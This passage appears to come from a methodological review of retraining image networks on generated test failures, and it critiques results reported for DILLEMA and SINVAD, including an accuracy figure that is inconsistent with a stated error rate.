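The evidence for retraining on a fixed collection of generated failures is weaker. *DILLEMA* reports that retraining a network for dividing street scenes into roads, cars and other regions raised its overlap with the correct regions from 72.45% to 80.32% on generated images and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original test set. The network therefore improved somewhat beyond the generated images, but these results don't show whether it resists changes that the tool can't produce.

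Their result for photographs is harder to interpret. They report a 20.19% improvement in accuracy on the original test set, but elsewhere give the network's error rate on that set as 5.26%, so its accuracy could rise by at most 5.26 percentage points.

Retraining can also make the network worse if the failures aren't real. Adding SINVAD's house numbers to the training data with their original labels would mostly train the network to label other digits as "5". The tester should check the labels first, retrain, and then run a new search with the same budget from new starting images. A second search over a different kind of perturbation would show how far the improvement extends. Retraining another copy on the same number of randomly perturbed images would show whether the images found by the search helped more than random ones.
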